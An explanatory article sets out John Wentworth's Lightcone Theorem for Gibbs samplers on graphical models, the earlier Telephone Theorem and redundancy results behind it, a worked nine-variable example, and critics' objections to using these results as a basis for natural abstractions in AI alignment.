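# The Lightcone Theorem in John Wentworth's theory of natural abstraction

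## The earlier foundations: the Telephone Theorem and redundant information

The Lightcone Theorem is a result in probability theory published in May 2023 by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He proposed it as a new mathematical basis for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, yet a few numbers, such as its speed of rotation and its temperature, cover nearly everything that a person standing next to it could use. In Wentworth's standard statement of the hypothesis, given on LessWrong's topic page *Natural Abstraction* (2022), the information that matters far away from most physical systems has far fewer dimensions than the systems themselves. The hypothesis also holds that these low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that many kinds of mind, human or artificial, will learn roughly the same ones.

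In the podcast interview AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth explained that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, depends on this in several ways. People care about trees and windows and hardly at all about quantum field fluctuations, so a good account of abstraction would greatly narrow the search for a description of human values. If neural networks form the same concepts as people, researchers can hope to find those concepts inside them. Even "agent" is an abstraction, since no physical barrier marks where an agent stops and its environment begins. Wentworth's everyday evidence was that children learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, picking the right rule from all possible ways of sorting one-megabyte images would take 2 to the power of a million examples, so children must start with some idea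 of which things a word could refer to.

Wentworth's mathematics deals with the part of the hypothesis about information far away. It does not yet deal with minds.

### Graphical models and Gibbs samplers

As an example, five rooms, A to E, stand in a row, each with a thermometer, and heat passes only through the shared walls. A graphical model of the readings is a probability distribution over all five, together with a graph showing which ones interact directly. Here the graph is a line, with edges between A and B, B and C, and so on. The distance between two readings is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, so A and D are at distance 3. The reading in C is a Markov blanket between A and B on one side and D and E on the other, which means that someone who knows C learns nothing more about D and E from A and B. If the building were draughtier and all five readings rose and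 fell with the weather, a modeller might add the weather as a further variable, called a latent, to explain the pattern.

Resampling room C means discarding its reading and drawing a new one from its distribution conditional on the other four readings. Only B and D affect the draw, since they are C's neighbours. A Gibbs sampler repeats this for room after room. If the starting readings come from the model's distribution, the readings after any number of steps follow that distribution too, although the individual values have changed. Statisticians use such samplers to generate typical states of large models, and they want the starting state to stop mattering as soon as possible. Wentworth wanted to know what information about the starting state remains in the final state.

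### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem (2021) treats every long-range influence as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and it often comes out garbled. The theorem considers a starting region M₀ surrounded by Markov blankets M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each enclosing the one before, like nested spheres in spacetime. Any information that Mₙ₊₁ carries about M₀ has come through Mₙ.

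1. Let I(M₀; Mₙ) be the mutual information between the origin and the nth blanket: the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Passing a message on cannot add information about its source, so I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).
2. Mutual information is never negative. A finite quantity that can only fall, and has a floor at zero, converges to some limit.
3. Far enough out, therefore, the total loss between one blanket and any later one is smaller than any ε one cares to name. This loss equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ), which measures what Mₙ would still add about the origin for someone who already knew Mₙ₊ₖ.
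4. Since that addition is almost nothing, the two blankets support almost the same conclusions about the origin: P(M₀ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊ₖ).

The conditional distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ), written fₙ(Mₙ), contains all the information the nth blanket has about the origin, and it converges to a limit as n grows. Wentworth called the relation fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), which holds in the limit, a deterministic constraint. In physicists' terms, f is a conserved quantity. Information that shrinks by a fixed fraction at every blanket, however small the fraction, vanishes in the limit, so only information that passes almost perfectly from one blanket to the next lasts. Wentworth gave a proof sketch, and Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) supplied the full formal proof in *Natural Abstractions* about a year and a half later.

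Wentworth's physical example is a sealed box of gas. The blankets are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, so "far away" here means far in the future. Collisions amplify small uncertainties about a molecule's path, and its present velocity soon becomes useless for inferring its original one. The total energy, however, is the same in every snapshot, so a late snapshot is enough to determine the initial energy exactly. The number of molecules and the volume of the box also stay fixed. These three quantities, or equivalently temperature, pressure and density, are the variables physicists use to describe a gas.

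Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had independently come to a similar hope, explained why this matters for other minds. Suppose the task is to predict the velocity of particle number 57 after a long time. A near-perfect simulation of the whole box would do it. Without one, a superintelligence can do no better than a physics student who knows the energy and works out the resulting distribution of velocities. Extra intelligence doesn't improve the prediction across the wide range of ability between the student's level and the level needed for the simulation, and every mind in that range has reason to use the concept of energy.

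The constraint need not hold exactly at any finite stage. Wentworth illustrates this with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new strings to match it, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and throws the original away. They then do the same with each new string, and so on. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and the error in their average length, relative to the original, has standard deviation σ√(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. Information about the original therefore survives forever. No generation of strings exactly matches the one before, but the averages of successive generations agree more and more closely.

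The surviving information also depends on which blankets one draws. This is more awkward, because a theory of natural concepts ought not to need a different summary for each direction. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Blankets extending along one beam yield a different summary from blankets extending along the other, and in most directions neither signal gets through.

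### Redundant information

Wentworth (2022), in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, removed that dependence. He had noticed that information that survives being passed through many successive blankets must be present in every distant blanket, and so in many places at once. This suggested defining abstractions directly by their redundancy.

The surface of the gear spinning in the gearbox can be divided into many small patches of a hundred or so atoms each. The average motion of the atoms in any one patch gives a good estimate of how fast the whole gear turns. If we discard all knowledge of one patch, the others still determine the rotation speed, so new velocities drawn for that patch must match it. The other patches don't determine the thermal motion of the patch's individual atoms, so the new draw changes it.

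The general way to find redundant information is to run a Gibbs sampler. The sampler starts from a state X⁰, which assigns a value to every variable. It picks one variable at random, resamples it given all the others, and repeats this for T steps to reach a state Xᵀ. The redundant information is the information about X⁰ that remains in Xᵀ as T grows without limit. Let F(X⁰) be a summary that contains all of it.

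Very little information survives endless resampling. If a slip of paper records without error how a coin fell, either one is enough to restore the other after it is discarded. But if the record has a 10 per cent chance of error, each round of resampling has roughly a 20 per cent chance of losing the original result, and a hundred rounds destroy practically all trace of it.

The same thing happens in any finite system whose states all have some positive probability. Given enough time, the sampler reaches the same distribution from every starting point, so the final state holds no information about X⁰. Wentworth worked out how long this takes for a stick and N independent measurements of its length, each with error σ. Each round resamples the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. This moves the average measurement by about σ√(2/N) in a random direction, so after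 T rounds it has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). With 10,000 measurements, 50 rounds shift the average by about a tenth of σ, while five million rounds shift it by more than 30σ, and the original length can no longer be recovered. The abstraction exists while N is much larger than T, a condition that fails when a finite system runs forever. Wentworth therefore let the number of variables go to infinity as well. He left open the order in which to take the two limits and hoped a mathematician would resolve this.

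In the infinite setting he could connect resampling with the Telephone Theorem. Suppose some quantity links a blanket B₁ to blankets arbitrarily far out. By the Telephone Theorem, one can compute it from each distant blanket separately. When the sampler redraws a variable in one blanket, the others stay as they were and still determine the quantity, so the new value has to agree with them. The quantity survives resampling and so belongs to F. Once F is known, nothing else remains to link the distant regions. In symbols, for every infinite sequence of nested, non-overlapping blankets B₁, B₂, …,

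I(B₁; Bₙ | F(X)) → 0 as n → ∞.

For the gear, where the blankets are nested layers of metal, this means that the rattling of far-apart chunks is independent given the overall rotation. The same F works for all directions.

### Broken proofs and missing steps

Wentworth said he aimed for a physicist's level of rigour and expected subtle errors in the proofs. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* also contained a theorem that resampling preserves locality, meaning that, given the conserved information, each variable would still interact directly only with its neighbours in the original graph. Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of this was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. The error was serious, and it also undermines his proof sketch for the formula above, which begins from the locality theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner outlined an alternative argument that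 needs only the original Telephone Theorem, but it reaches a weaker conclusion, that F contains the surviving information of every nested sequence. They did not turn the outline into a proof and were not certain that anyone could.

Wentworth had a further hope that depended on the same theorem. In statistical mechanics, knowing a gas's energy also determines the shape of the distribution over its molecules, which is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes the least beyond the given energy. Wentworth hoped that the details of any system, given its abstractions, would take a similar form, and he planned to use a generalized version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem to show it. He also wanted a compact way to store such distributions, because a plain table of probabilities for the patches of wood in a chair grows exponentially with the number of patches, while a computer can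 store a maximum-entropy distribution as a short list of features and weights. By March 2023 the proof had failed, and Wentworth put the chance that the whole statement was wrong at 80 per cent.

The experiments also stalled without efficient ways to compute abstractions. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but nearly two years after announcing a project to test it, he had published no major test. He had also not written up two attempts to calculate natural abstractions. One, in the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules), mostly did not work. The other, in an image-generating network, went better.

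The hypothesis depends on the summaries being low-dimensional. Wentworth had declared the claim about low-dimensional summaries "basically proven" by the redundancy results, while noting that they did not yet address dimension. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that dimension was exactly what the claim was about. They were right. If every blanket copies the previous one perfectly, the Telephone Theorem still applies, but no information is lost and the surviving "summary" is as large as the system. Wentworth conceded the point in a reply under their post, writing that he had been overexcited and had let intuitions from physics persuade him that there would be few conserved quantities.

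The choice of variables was more contentious. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Each particle's position reveals the sign of the other's, so the shared sign survives resampling. One can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. A resampled centre of mass can then land on either side of zero, so the redundant information is lost even though the physical system is the same. Wentworth answered that the universe has a strongly preferred division into variables because interactions are local, and that no reasonable description combines distant patches of spacetime. He would let the sampler redraw small groups of variables at once to handle neighbouring pairs that are tightly coupled only to each other. One of his critics remained doubtful, since physicists reasonably describe large collections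 of particles by their centre of mass. Neither side had a rule that fully determines the choice of variables, though locality narrows it.

A reader commenting on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* raised a related worry. Redrawing a patch of a gear requires a probability distribution, and if that distribution expresses an observer's uncertainty, the resulting abstractions may vary with the observer. Wentworth generally answered such questions by saying that he was working from a "God's eye" model of the world, and that he expected any agent inside it to be able to make useful measurements only of the abstractions found there.

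All these results concern the amount of information, not its form. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled version of a message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Two minds could hold the same abstraction in this sense and still be unable to translate between their concepts, which would remove much of the benefit for alignment. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he had worked mainly on representation over the previous month.

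### The trouble with infinity

The most damaging criticism concerned the infinite limits. Chan, Lang and Jenner observe that a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but that in another galaxy, or at the heat death of the universe, noise has erased any information about it. Taken literally, the Telephone Theorem would therefore exclude the example Wentworth used to explain redundancy. Most useful concepts apply at intermediate distances, where the theorems have no consequences.

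In a review later the same month, Soares reached the same objection by trying to apply the mathematics to windows. Much about one window can be inferred from others, so "window" seems a good candidate for a natural abstraction, but there are only finitely many windows. He also built an infinite example in which the mutual information in the limit differs from the limit of the mutual information in ever larger finite systems, so the infinite theorem can't be relied on even for very large finite cases. He noted that physicists often use equations that work well as finite approximations but break down at infinity, whereas Wentworth's worked at infinity and gave no results for finite cases. Soares thought this could quite plausibly be fixed. He was more concerned that a notion loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture and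 training would determine which of them it used.

Wentworth accepted the objection about finite systems from both Soares and Chan, Lang and Jenner. He told Soares that they had talked when he was especially optimistic about how widely the mathematics applied, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend it to finite approximations. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the problem partly justified his informal style, since there was little use in polishing proofs for a setting he expected to abandon. The obvious repair, adding error terms to each step of the old arguments, gave weak bounds. Two months later, the Lightcone Theorem avoided error terms by stopping the sampler after a finite number of steps.

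## The Lightcone Theorem: statement, proof and a worked example

In *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth (2023) obtains exact independence in a finite graphical model after a finite number of sampling steps. He wrote that a year earlier he would have expected such a result to hold only approximately, and only for a large number of steps.

### The statement

The theorem concerns a graphical model of variables X₁, …, Xₙ. If the model is directed, with arrows running from causes to effects, two causes of the same effect also count as neighbours, because someone who knows the effect can learn about one cause from the other. A Gibbs sampler runs on the model under three conditions:

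1. The starting state X⁰ follows the model's own distribution. Statisticians say that the sampler starts in equilibrium.
2. At each step the sampler resamples a set of variables, no two of them adjacent, using the current values of their neighbours. It leaves all other variables as they are.
3. The sampler stops after T steps, in the state Xᵀ.

Then, given X⁰, any sets of variables in Xᵀ that lie at least 2T apart in the graph are independent. For regions R₁, …, Rₘ that far from one another,

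P(Xᵀ(R₁), …, Xᵀ(Rₘ) | X⁰) = P(Xᵀ(R₁) | X⁰) × … × P(Xᵀ(Rₘ) | X⁰).

The ban on resampling neighbours together keeps the sampler correct. Suppose two variables, each +1 or −1, agree 90 per cent of the time. A sampler that redraws both at once, each from the other's old value, produces pairs that agree about 76 per cent of the time. Redrawing one and then the other keeps the agreement at 90 per cent. Early attempts to update every variable in parallel usually failed to converge to the intended distribution, according to *Probabilistic Duality for Parallel Gibbs Sampling without Graph Coloring* (2016). A common remedy is to give neighbouring variables different colours, then redraw one colour at a time. A line needs only two colours, so two steps redraw every variable, however long the line is.

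The independence itself does not require equilibrium. A reader of the post pointed this out, and Wentworth agreed that the conclusion holds for any starting distribution. Equilibrium matters because it gives Xᵀ the same distribution as the original variables X, so that

P(X = x) = Σ P(Xᵀ = x | X⁰ = x⁰) P(X⁰ = x⁰),

where the sum runs over all starting states x⁰. This makes X⁰ a latent that generates the original model. A sampler that started with every variable at +1 would also produce independent values at a distance, but after a few steps its output would not yet follow the model's distribution. It would therefore explain nothing about why distant variables in the model are correlated.

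The same reader objected that, once X⁰ is known, Xᵀ no longer follows the model's distribution. If a long chain passes a fair coin's result from A to B without error, B is heads half the time, yet given X⁰ the final value of B is certain. Wentworth answered that any latent has this effect. Given the bias of a loaded die, the rolls are independent, and their distribution differs from the one someone would use without knowing the bias. Only the average over all possible biases has to match that distribution. X⁰ corresponds to the bias, although it guarantees independence only between variables that are far enough apart.

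### The proof by freezing a wall

For any region R, Wentworth compares the real sampler with an altered one that never resamples the variables at distance exactly T from R. This alteration is a do() operation from causal inference, an intervention that holds variables at chosen values regardless of their usual causes.

1. The frozen variables form a wall around R. Their values never change, so anyone who knows X⁰ knows them at every step.
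2. Every path from the inside of the wall to the outside passes through it. When the altered sampler redraws a variable inside, it uses only values from the inside and the wall, and likewise for the outside. Given X⁰, the two sides therefore develop independently.
3. Freezing can change the values on the wall from the first step onwards. At the second step the change can reach variables one edge from the wall, and at the third step two edges. After T steps it has reached at most T − 1 edges in either direction, which means distances 1 to 2T − 1 from R.
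4. R itself is at distance 0, and the far region begins at 2T, so the change has reached neither. It can't have affected X⁰, which came before it. The joint distribution of X⁰, the final values in R and the final values in the far region is therefore the same for both samplers, and the independence found in the altered sampler also holds in the real one.

The name comes from the third step. In relativity, the lightcone of an event contains everything a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. Here, a signal can travel at most one edge per step. To extend the result to many regions, one separates R₁ from all the others together, then R₂ from those that remain, and so on.

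### A shorter proof and a slightly better bound

A reader asked whether the proof could be simpler, since two variables moving towards each other at one edge per step cannot meet before each has covered half the distance. Wentworth replied that this would probably work. The simpler argument does work, and spelling it out slightly improves the theorem.

Each draw can be written as a fixed function of the neighbours' current values and a fresh random number used only in that draw. The final value of variable i then depends on X⁰ and some of these random numbers. At the last step, the number must be drawn at i. At the step before, it can be drawn at i or a neighbour, and at the first step it can be drawn up to T − 1 edges away. Two variables that depend on the same random number are therefore at most 2(T − 1) = 2T − 2 edges apart. Variables at least 2T − 1 edges apart share no random numbers,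 so they are independent given X⁰.

So for T ≥ 1, a distance of 2T − 1 is enough. The original proof requires one more edge because the wall takes up a layer of variables. In general the bound cannot be lowered further, since two variables 2T − 2 apart may both depend on a draw made halfway between them.

The argument also requires that the schedule, which determines the variables to resample at each step, not be a further source of shared randomness. Suppose the variables form a line, and in a single step one coin toss decides whether the sampler redraws the odd-numbered or the even-numbered ones. Suppose also that in X⁰ the two neighbours of variable 2 have opposite values, as do those of variable 8, so that a redrawn value at either place is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Variables 2 and 8 each change with probability 1/4. Both change with probability 1/8, twice what independence would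 allow, because the same coin toss determines whether they are redrawn. One must therefore either fix the schedule in advance or treat it as known along with X⁰. The sampler in Wentworth's earlier work on redundant information, which picked one variable at random at every step, would need the same treatment.

Some random schedules weaken the theorem only slightly. *What can be sampled locally?* (Feng, Sun and Yin, 2017) gives an algorithm in which every variable draws a random number at each step, and the sampler resamples the variables whose numbers are higher than all their neighbours' numbers. Since no single random choice affects the whole graph, distant variables remain independent given X⁰ alone. Comparing numbers between neighbours does carry influence one edge further on each side, so the distance needed for independence rises to 2T + 1.

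### Nine variables in a chain

In this example, nine variables sit in a row. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and neighbours agree with probability 0.9. The correlation between neighbours is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the correlation between variables d edges apart is 0.8ᵈ, so variables 2 and 6 have a correlation of 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

The sampler runs for two steps, first redrawing the odd sites and then the even ones. When both neighbours of a site are +1, the new value is +1 with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 98.8 per cent. When the neighbours disagree, the new value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Equivalently, the new value is a copy of a randomly chosen neighbour with probability 40/41 and a fair coin toss with probability 1/41. Each end site has only one neighbour, and its new value matches that neighbour's with probability 0.9.

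The new value at site 2 depends on the new values at 1 and 3, which depend on the starting values at 2 and 4. The new value at site 6 depends on the new values at 5 and 7, which depend on the starting values at 4, 6 and 8. No random draw affects both sites, so the correlation between their new values given X⁰ is exactly zero.

All of the original correlation has to come through X⁰. Given the starting values x₂, x₄, x₆ and x₈, the expected final value is about 0.628x₂ + 0.238x₄ at site 2, and 0.238x₄ + 0.476x₆ + 0.238x₈ at site 6. The two expressions share x₄, and the starting values are correlated with each other. Over the equilibrium distribution of X⁰, the covariance of the two expressions is 0.41, the same as the correlation in the original chain.

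Sites 2 and 4 are two edges apart, one fewer than the sharper bound requires. They remain dependent even given all of X⁰, because both draws use the new value at site 3. If sites 2 and 6 start at +1 and site 4 starts at −1, the new value at site 3 is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If it is +1, sites 2 and 4 become +1 with probabilities of about 94 and 74 per cent. If it is −1, those probabilities are 45 and 26 per cent.

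This leftover dependence is usually small. Averaged over starting states, the covariance between sites 2 and 4 given X⁰ is about 0.05, compared with 0.64 in the original chain. A reader mentioned a parallel in quantum many-body physics, where correlations are exactly zero outside a lightcone and nearly zero for some distance inside its edge, because disturbances usually travel more slowly than the maximum speed. The theorem guarantees independence at a certain distance, but much of the dependence may disappear at shorter distances.

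### Choosing T

The modeller chooses the number of steps and must trade the reach of the theorem against the amount of detail in the latent. The chain of nine has 36 pairs of sites, and its diameter, the greatest distance between any two, is 8.

| Steps T | Pairs at least 2T apart | Pairs at least 2T − 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 36 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

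At T = 0 the sampler has not yet run, so X⁰ is the whole system and the independence is trivial, because knowing X⁰ fixes every variable. After one step, half the sites still have their starting values, so X⁰ is still a very large "summary". From T = 5 onwards, 2T exceeds the diameter and the theorem no longer covers any pair of sites. Densely connected models reach this point immediately. If every variable is adjacent to every other, the sampler can redraw only one at a time, and no two variables are more than one edge apart.

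A large T is attractive because resampling erases detail. In *Information percolation and cutoff for the stochastic Ising model*, Lubetzky and Sly (2014) analyse how quickly this happens by tracing each final value backwards through the updates that produced it. A trace ends at an update that did not depend on the neighbours or, if it meets none, at the starting state. Two final values are dependent when their traces merge.

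In a long version of the chain, away from the ends, each step back has a 1/41 chance of ending the trace. After 28 steps, about half the final values no longer depend on the starting state. The surviving traces have moved left and right at random, typically by about five edges, so what remains of X⁰ is more like a set of local averages than a record of individual sites. But by then the theorem in its original form covers only sites at least 56 edges apart. Their correlation in the original chain is 0.8⁵⁶, or about four in a million, so there is almost no correlation for X⁰ to explain.

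In a large enough system, a modeller can erase the starting state while 2T is still much smaller than the graph's diameter. For a ring of n such variables, Lubetzky and Sly proved that the time needed to lose practically all trace of a typical starting state grows with the logarithm of n, while the diameter grows in proportion to n. But for X⁰ to be an interesting latent, the system also needs some correlation that extends well beyond 2T. A chain whose correlations halve every three edges has no such correlation, but a gear does, because its rotation connects patches of metal on opposite sides of it.

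### The charge that the theorem is obvious

The reader who asked about equilibrium also couldn't see why the result had surprised Wentworth. They argued that if only X⁰ could have affected both sets of variables, the sets must be independent once X⁰ is known. Wentworth accepted this summary and agreed that the theorem is "pretty obvious once you see it". He said the key was to notice that a distance of 2T rules out any other common influence, which had been much less obvious before he knew to look for it. Another reader said they had pointed out something very similar some time before. A third said that a lightcone appears in any system where only neighbours interact and each interaction takes time, and assumed that Wentworth must be claiming something much less trivial. A later critic, who had trouble connecting Wentworth's work to anything real, linked to this exchange as evidence that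 his theorems were apparently obviously true.

The readers were right about the mathematics. Feng and colleagues had stated the central fact in one line six years earlier, for networks of processors that exchange messages with their neighbours and each have their own source of randomness. After t rounds, the outputs of any two processors more than 2t apart are independent. Setting t = T − 1 gives the bound of 2T − 1 derived above.

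They used it to prove that no fast local procedure can sample from a model with correlations over long distances, because a few rounds of messages cannot create such correlations. For some graphs, drawing a random set of non-adjacent points takes a number of rounds proportional to the diameter, even if every processor knows the whole graph.

Wentworth's sampler avoids this limit because it starts in equilibrium, with the long-range correlations already present in X⁰, and only has to pass them on. Feng and colleagues showed that local randomness cannot produce distant correlations, and the fact they used to show this implies here that X⁰ must contain everything responsible for them. Wentworth's contribution was to use the sampler's starting state as a latent for the model, which makes the proof easy.

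## From the theorem to abstractions: the programme and the objections

X⁰ explains every correlation between distant parts of a system, but it is not yet an abstraction, because it has a value for every variable. For a gear, it would list the state of every atom. Wentworth's next step was to keep only the part of X⁰ that affects the final state. He described this half of his post as more speculative than the theorem, and the plan has two large gaps.

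### The smallest exact summary

Wentworth defines the latent Λ as a function:

Λ(X⁰) = (x ↦ ln P(X = x | X⁰)).

Here X is the sampler's final state, Xᵀ. For each possible final state x, Λ gives the log probability that the sampler ends in x if it starts from X⁰. If two starting states lead to the same probabilities, they have the same Λ, and the final state gives no information about which of the two the sampler started from.

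1. Λ loses nothing relevant. It contains every probability P(X = x | X⁰), so someone who knows Λ can predict X as well as someone who knows all of X⁰. Regions that are independent given X⁰ are therefore independent given Λ.
2. No exact summary is smaller. Suppose some other summary G(X⁰) also predicts X as well as X⁰ does. Anyone who has G can work out P(X = x | X⁰) for every x and take logarithms, which gives Λ. So G contains at least as much information as Λ.

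In the nine-variable chain, the sampler redraws the odd sites first, so the five odd starting values have no effect and Λ drops them. It keeps all four even values, since each of their 16 combinations gives a different distribution over final states. The exact Λ contains these four values however long the sampler runs, because the expected final values at the even sites are an invertible linear function of them after any number of rounds. After a thousand rounds, however, no experiment could detect their influence.

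If neighbours always agree, the chain is nine copies of one coin toss and Λ is a single bit. If they agree 99.9 per cent of the time, Λ again takes 16 values, although the four even sites all match in more than 99 per cent of cases and any one of them would work as a summary. In a longer chain, the exact Λ keeps about half of all the sites. Even the slightest noise turns a one-bit summary into one that grows with the system, so the programme needed a theory of approximate summaries. Wentworth acknowledged that Λ need not be the smallest approximate summary or an efficient way to store the information, and he left both issues open.

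### Approximation

Wentworth's starting point for approximation was the sampler's transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of going from each state to each other state. An eigendecomposition splits this table into features of the starting state that fade independently, each at its own rate. For the even sites of the chain,

P(x after r rounds | x⁰) = π(x) × Σₖ λₖʳ φₖ(x⁰) φₖ(x),

where π(x) is the equilibrium probability of x, each φₖ is a numerical feature of a state, scaled so that its average square is 1, and λₖ is the fraction of that feature that survives one round. One feature is a constant with λ = 1, which carries no information. All the others fade, and an approximate summary would keep the slowest of them.

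In the chain, the feature that fades most slowly is roughly x₂ + 1.2x₄ + 1.2x₆ + x₈, which keeps 91 per cent of its strength each round. A feature that compares the left half with the right keeps 74 per cent. After ten rounds, the first has 40 per cent of its original strength and the second has 5 per cent. The chain is too short for the theorem to be informative after that many steps, but the fading illustrates the kind of summary Wentworth wanted, in which four values reduce, to a good approximation, to one weighted average.

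The method fails for improbable states, which is a serious defect because Λ consists of logarithms. Suppose all four even sites start at +1. The true probability that all four are −1 after one round is about 0.00003. If a modeller keeps only the constant and the slowest feature, the formula gives −0.12, which has no logarithm. An approximation that gives probability zero to a one-in-a-million event is off by only a millionth, but its relative entropy, the standard information-theoretic measure of the error, is infinite.

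Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell therefore considered decomposing the table of log-probabilities instead. Exponentiating an approximate logarithm always gives a positive number, and errors in logarithms are closer to what information theory measures. The drawback appears when T increases. Running a sampler for twice as long multiplies its transition matrix by itself, which simply squares every feature's λ. There is no such rule for the logarithm of a sum of products, so the features found for one value of T may not be right for another. Wentworth and Lorell were still looking for theorems to justify the log version.

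Both versions also start from a very large table. For nine two-valued variables, it has 512 rows and 512 columns, and each additional variable doubles both numbers.

### Efficient representation

Even one value of Λ is a list of 512 numbers for the chain, and for 300 two-valued variables it would have about 10⁹⁰ entries. To shorten the list, Wentworth borrowed a method from statistical mechanics. He divides most of the system into large regions R₁, …, Rₘ, at least 2T apart, and leaves out the gaps between them. By the Lightcone Theorem,

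ln P(X(R₁), …, X(Rₘ) | Λ) = ln P(X(R₁) | Λ) + … + ln P(X(Rₘ) | Λ).

One can then store a separate table for each region. Regions much wider than T can contain nearly all the variables. For example, in a three-dimensional grid with T = 10, cubes 1,000 sites wide with gaps of 19 sites between them contain about 94 per cent of the variables.

The equation is exact for the regions. The next step is to treat the sum as an approximation to ln P(X | Λ) for the whole system, including the gaps. Wentworth called this "extremely sketchy" and was still working out when the approximation was good enough. A physicist can safely ignore 6 per cent of the atoms when estimating the energy per atom, but omitting even a small part of a system can greatly change the probability of its exact state. For example, leaving out 100 independent fair coin tosses changes that probability by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

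### The generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Wentworth hoped to show that Λ itself has a simple form, using a theorem about statistical summaries. Someone who estimates the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a million measurements can discard the measurements once they have the sample mean and sample variance. The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, identifies the distributions that allow this. If independent samples x₁, …, xₙ come from the same distribution with parameters Θ, a summary of fixed size exists only when

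P(x₁, …, xₙ | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) × exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(xᵢ)) × Π h(xᵢ).

This is the exponential family. The data affect the estimate only through the sum of g(xᵢ), and for the normal distribution g(x) is the pair (x, x²). Readers of Wentworth's *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* pointed out that the theorem needs some technical conditions. The range of possible values must not depend on Θ. A uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown maximum violates this condition, and the largest measurement alone can summarize samples from it. The summary must also be smooth, because otherwise one could encode any number of measurements in the digits of a single number.

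*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends the result to variables that have different distributions and interact with a few neighbours. The proof is easiest to follow when the variables are independent given Θ:

1. Compare each Θ with a fixed reference value Θ₀ by taking ln[P(x | Θ)/P(x | Θ₀)]. Independence turns this into a sum with one term per variable.
2. If a summary of D numbers contains everything the data reveal about Θ, those D numbers determine the sum for every Θ.
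3. D numbers can't keep track of many unrelated contributions. All but at most D variables must therefore contribute through one shared sum of at most D dimensions, which gives the exponential form.

The remaining variables are exceptions and may depend on Θ in any way. When variables interact, exceptions occur in groups of neighbouring variables. If each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. For a circuit of simple logic gates, where Wentworth takes k = 6, a ten-number summary (D = 10) would mean fewer than 360 exceptions, however many variables the circuit has. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave a more formal proof in *Natural Abstractions* and extended the theorem to undirected models, but left some technical conditions to be clarified.

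To apply this to Λ, one must treat X⁰ as the data and the final state X as the parameter, because Λ summarizes what X⁰ reveals about X. The data should then be independent given the parameter, but the Lightcone Theorem instead shows that parts of X are independent given X⁰. Wentworth solved this by running the sampler backwards. In equilibrium, a redraw looks the same forwards and backwards in time, so the reversed process is also a Gibbs sampler, with its schedule reversed. Parts of X⁰ at least 2T apart are therefore independent given X. Unlike the original independence result, this argument requires the sampler to be in equilibrium.

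The argument then asks the reader to pretend that the separated regions make up all of X⁰. If Λ has at most half as many dimensions as the system has variables, the theorem would imply that Λ is equivalent to

f₁(X⁰(R₁)) + … + fₘ(X⁰(Rₘ)),

plus a limited number of exceptions. The angular momentum of a gear has this form, since each chunk of metal adds its own share. Wentworth acknowledged "a lot of handwaving" and presented this only as the sort of argument he hoped would work. It also assumes that Λ is fairly low-dimensional, which is much of what the natural abstraction hypothesis needs to establish.

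If it worked, it would give the distributions a maximum-entropy form and justify decomposing log-probabilities. In *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), Wentworth had wanted a stronger version, where every local variable contributes its own term, but that argument relied on the locality theorem whose proof later failed. The new argument replaces locality with independence between large regions, which he could prove, but the gaps make its result weaker. It also eases another problem that *Maxent and Abstractions* had identified: once approximations are allowed, the information that survives resampling may differ from the information that makes distant regions independent. By construction, the exact Λ survives resampling and makes distant regions independent, but nobody had shown that a shortened Λ would do both.

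*KPD is a weak obstruction*, a later post on the original theorem, argues that small summaries do not require independence. For example, if a joint distribution depends on the variables only through their total, the total is a sufficient summary, whatever the distribution's shape. This limits how far one can infer an exponential form from the existence of a small summary alone. The objection matters less to Wentworth's argument, which gets independence from the Lightcone Theorem, than to attempts to extend the conclusion to densely connected systems.

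### Example or foundation?

The reader who had called the theorem obvious also doubted its relevance. The reader argued that abstraction is interesting because people can ignore information that might have mattered, whereas this theorem seemed to discard only information that never could have. Wentworth replied that the sampler itself destroys much information in X⁰ that could have mattered but that noise almost always erases. The reader then asked why this required the Lightcone Theorem, since every Gibbs sampler in equilibrium loses information while preserving the overall distribution, and one could simply discard parts of X⁰ as long as that distribution was preserved.

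That condition is too weak, because an empty summary satisfies it. If one discards all of X⁰, the final state still has the right distribution on average. In Wentworth's comparison with a die of unknown bias, the rolls must also be independent given the latent, and the latent is useful only if it is much smaller than the full list of rolls. The Lightcone Theorem guarantees a latent that makes distant variables independent, but it was still open whether a small one exists.

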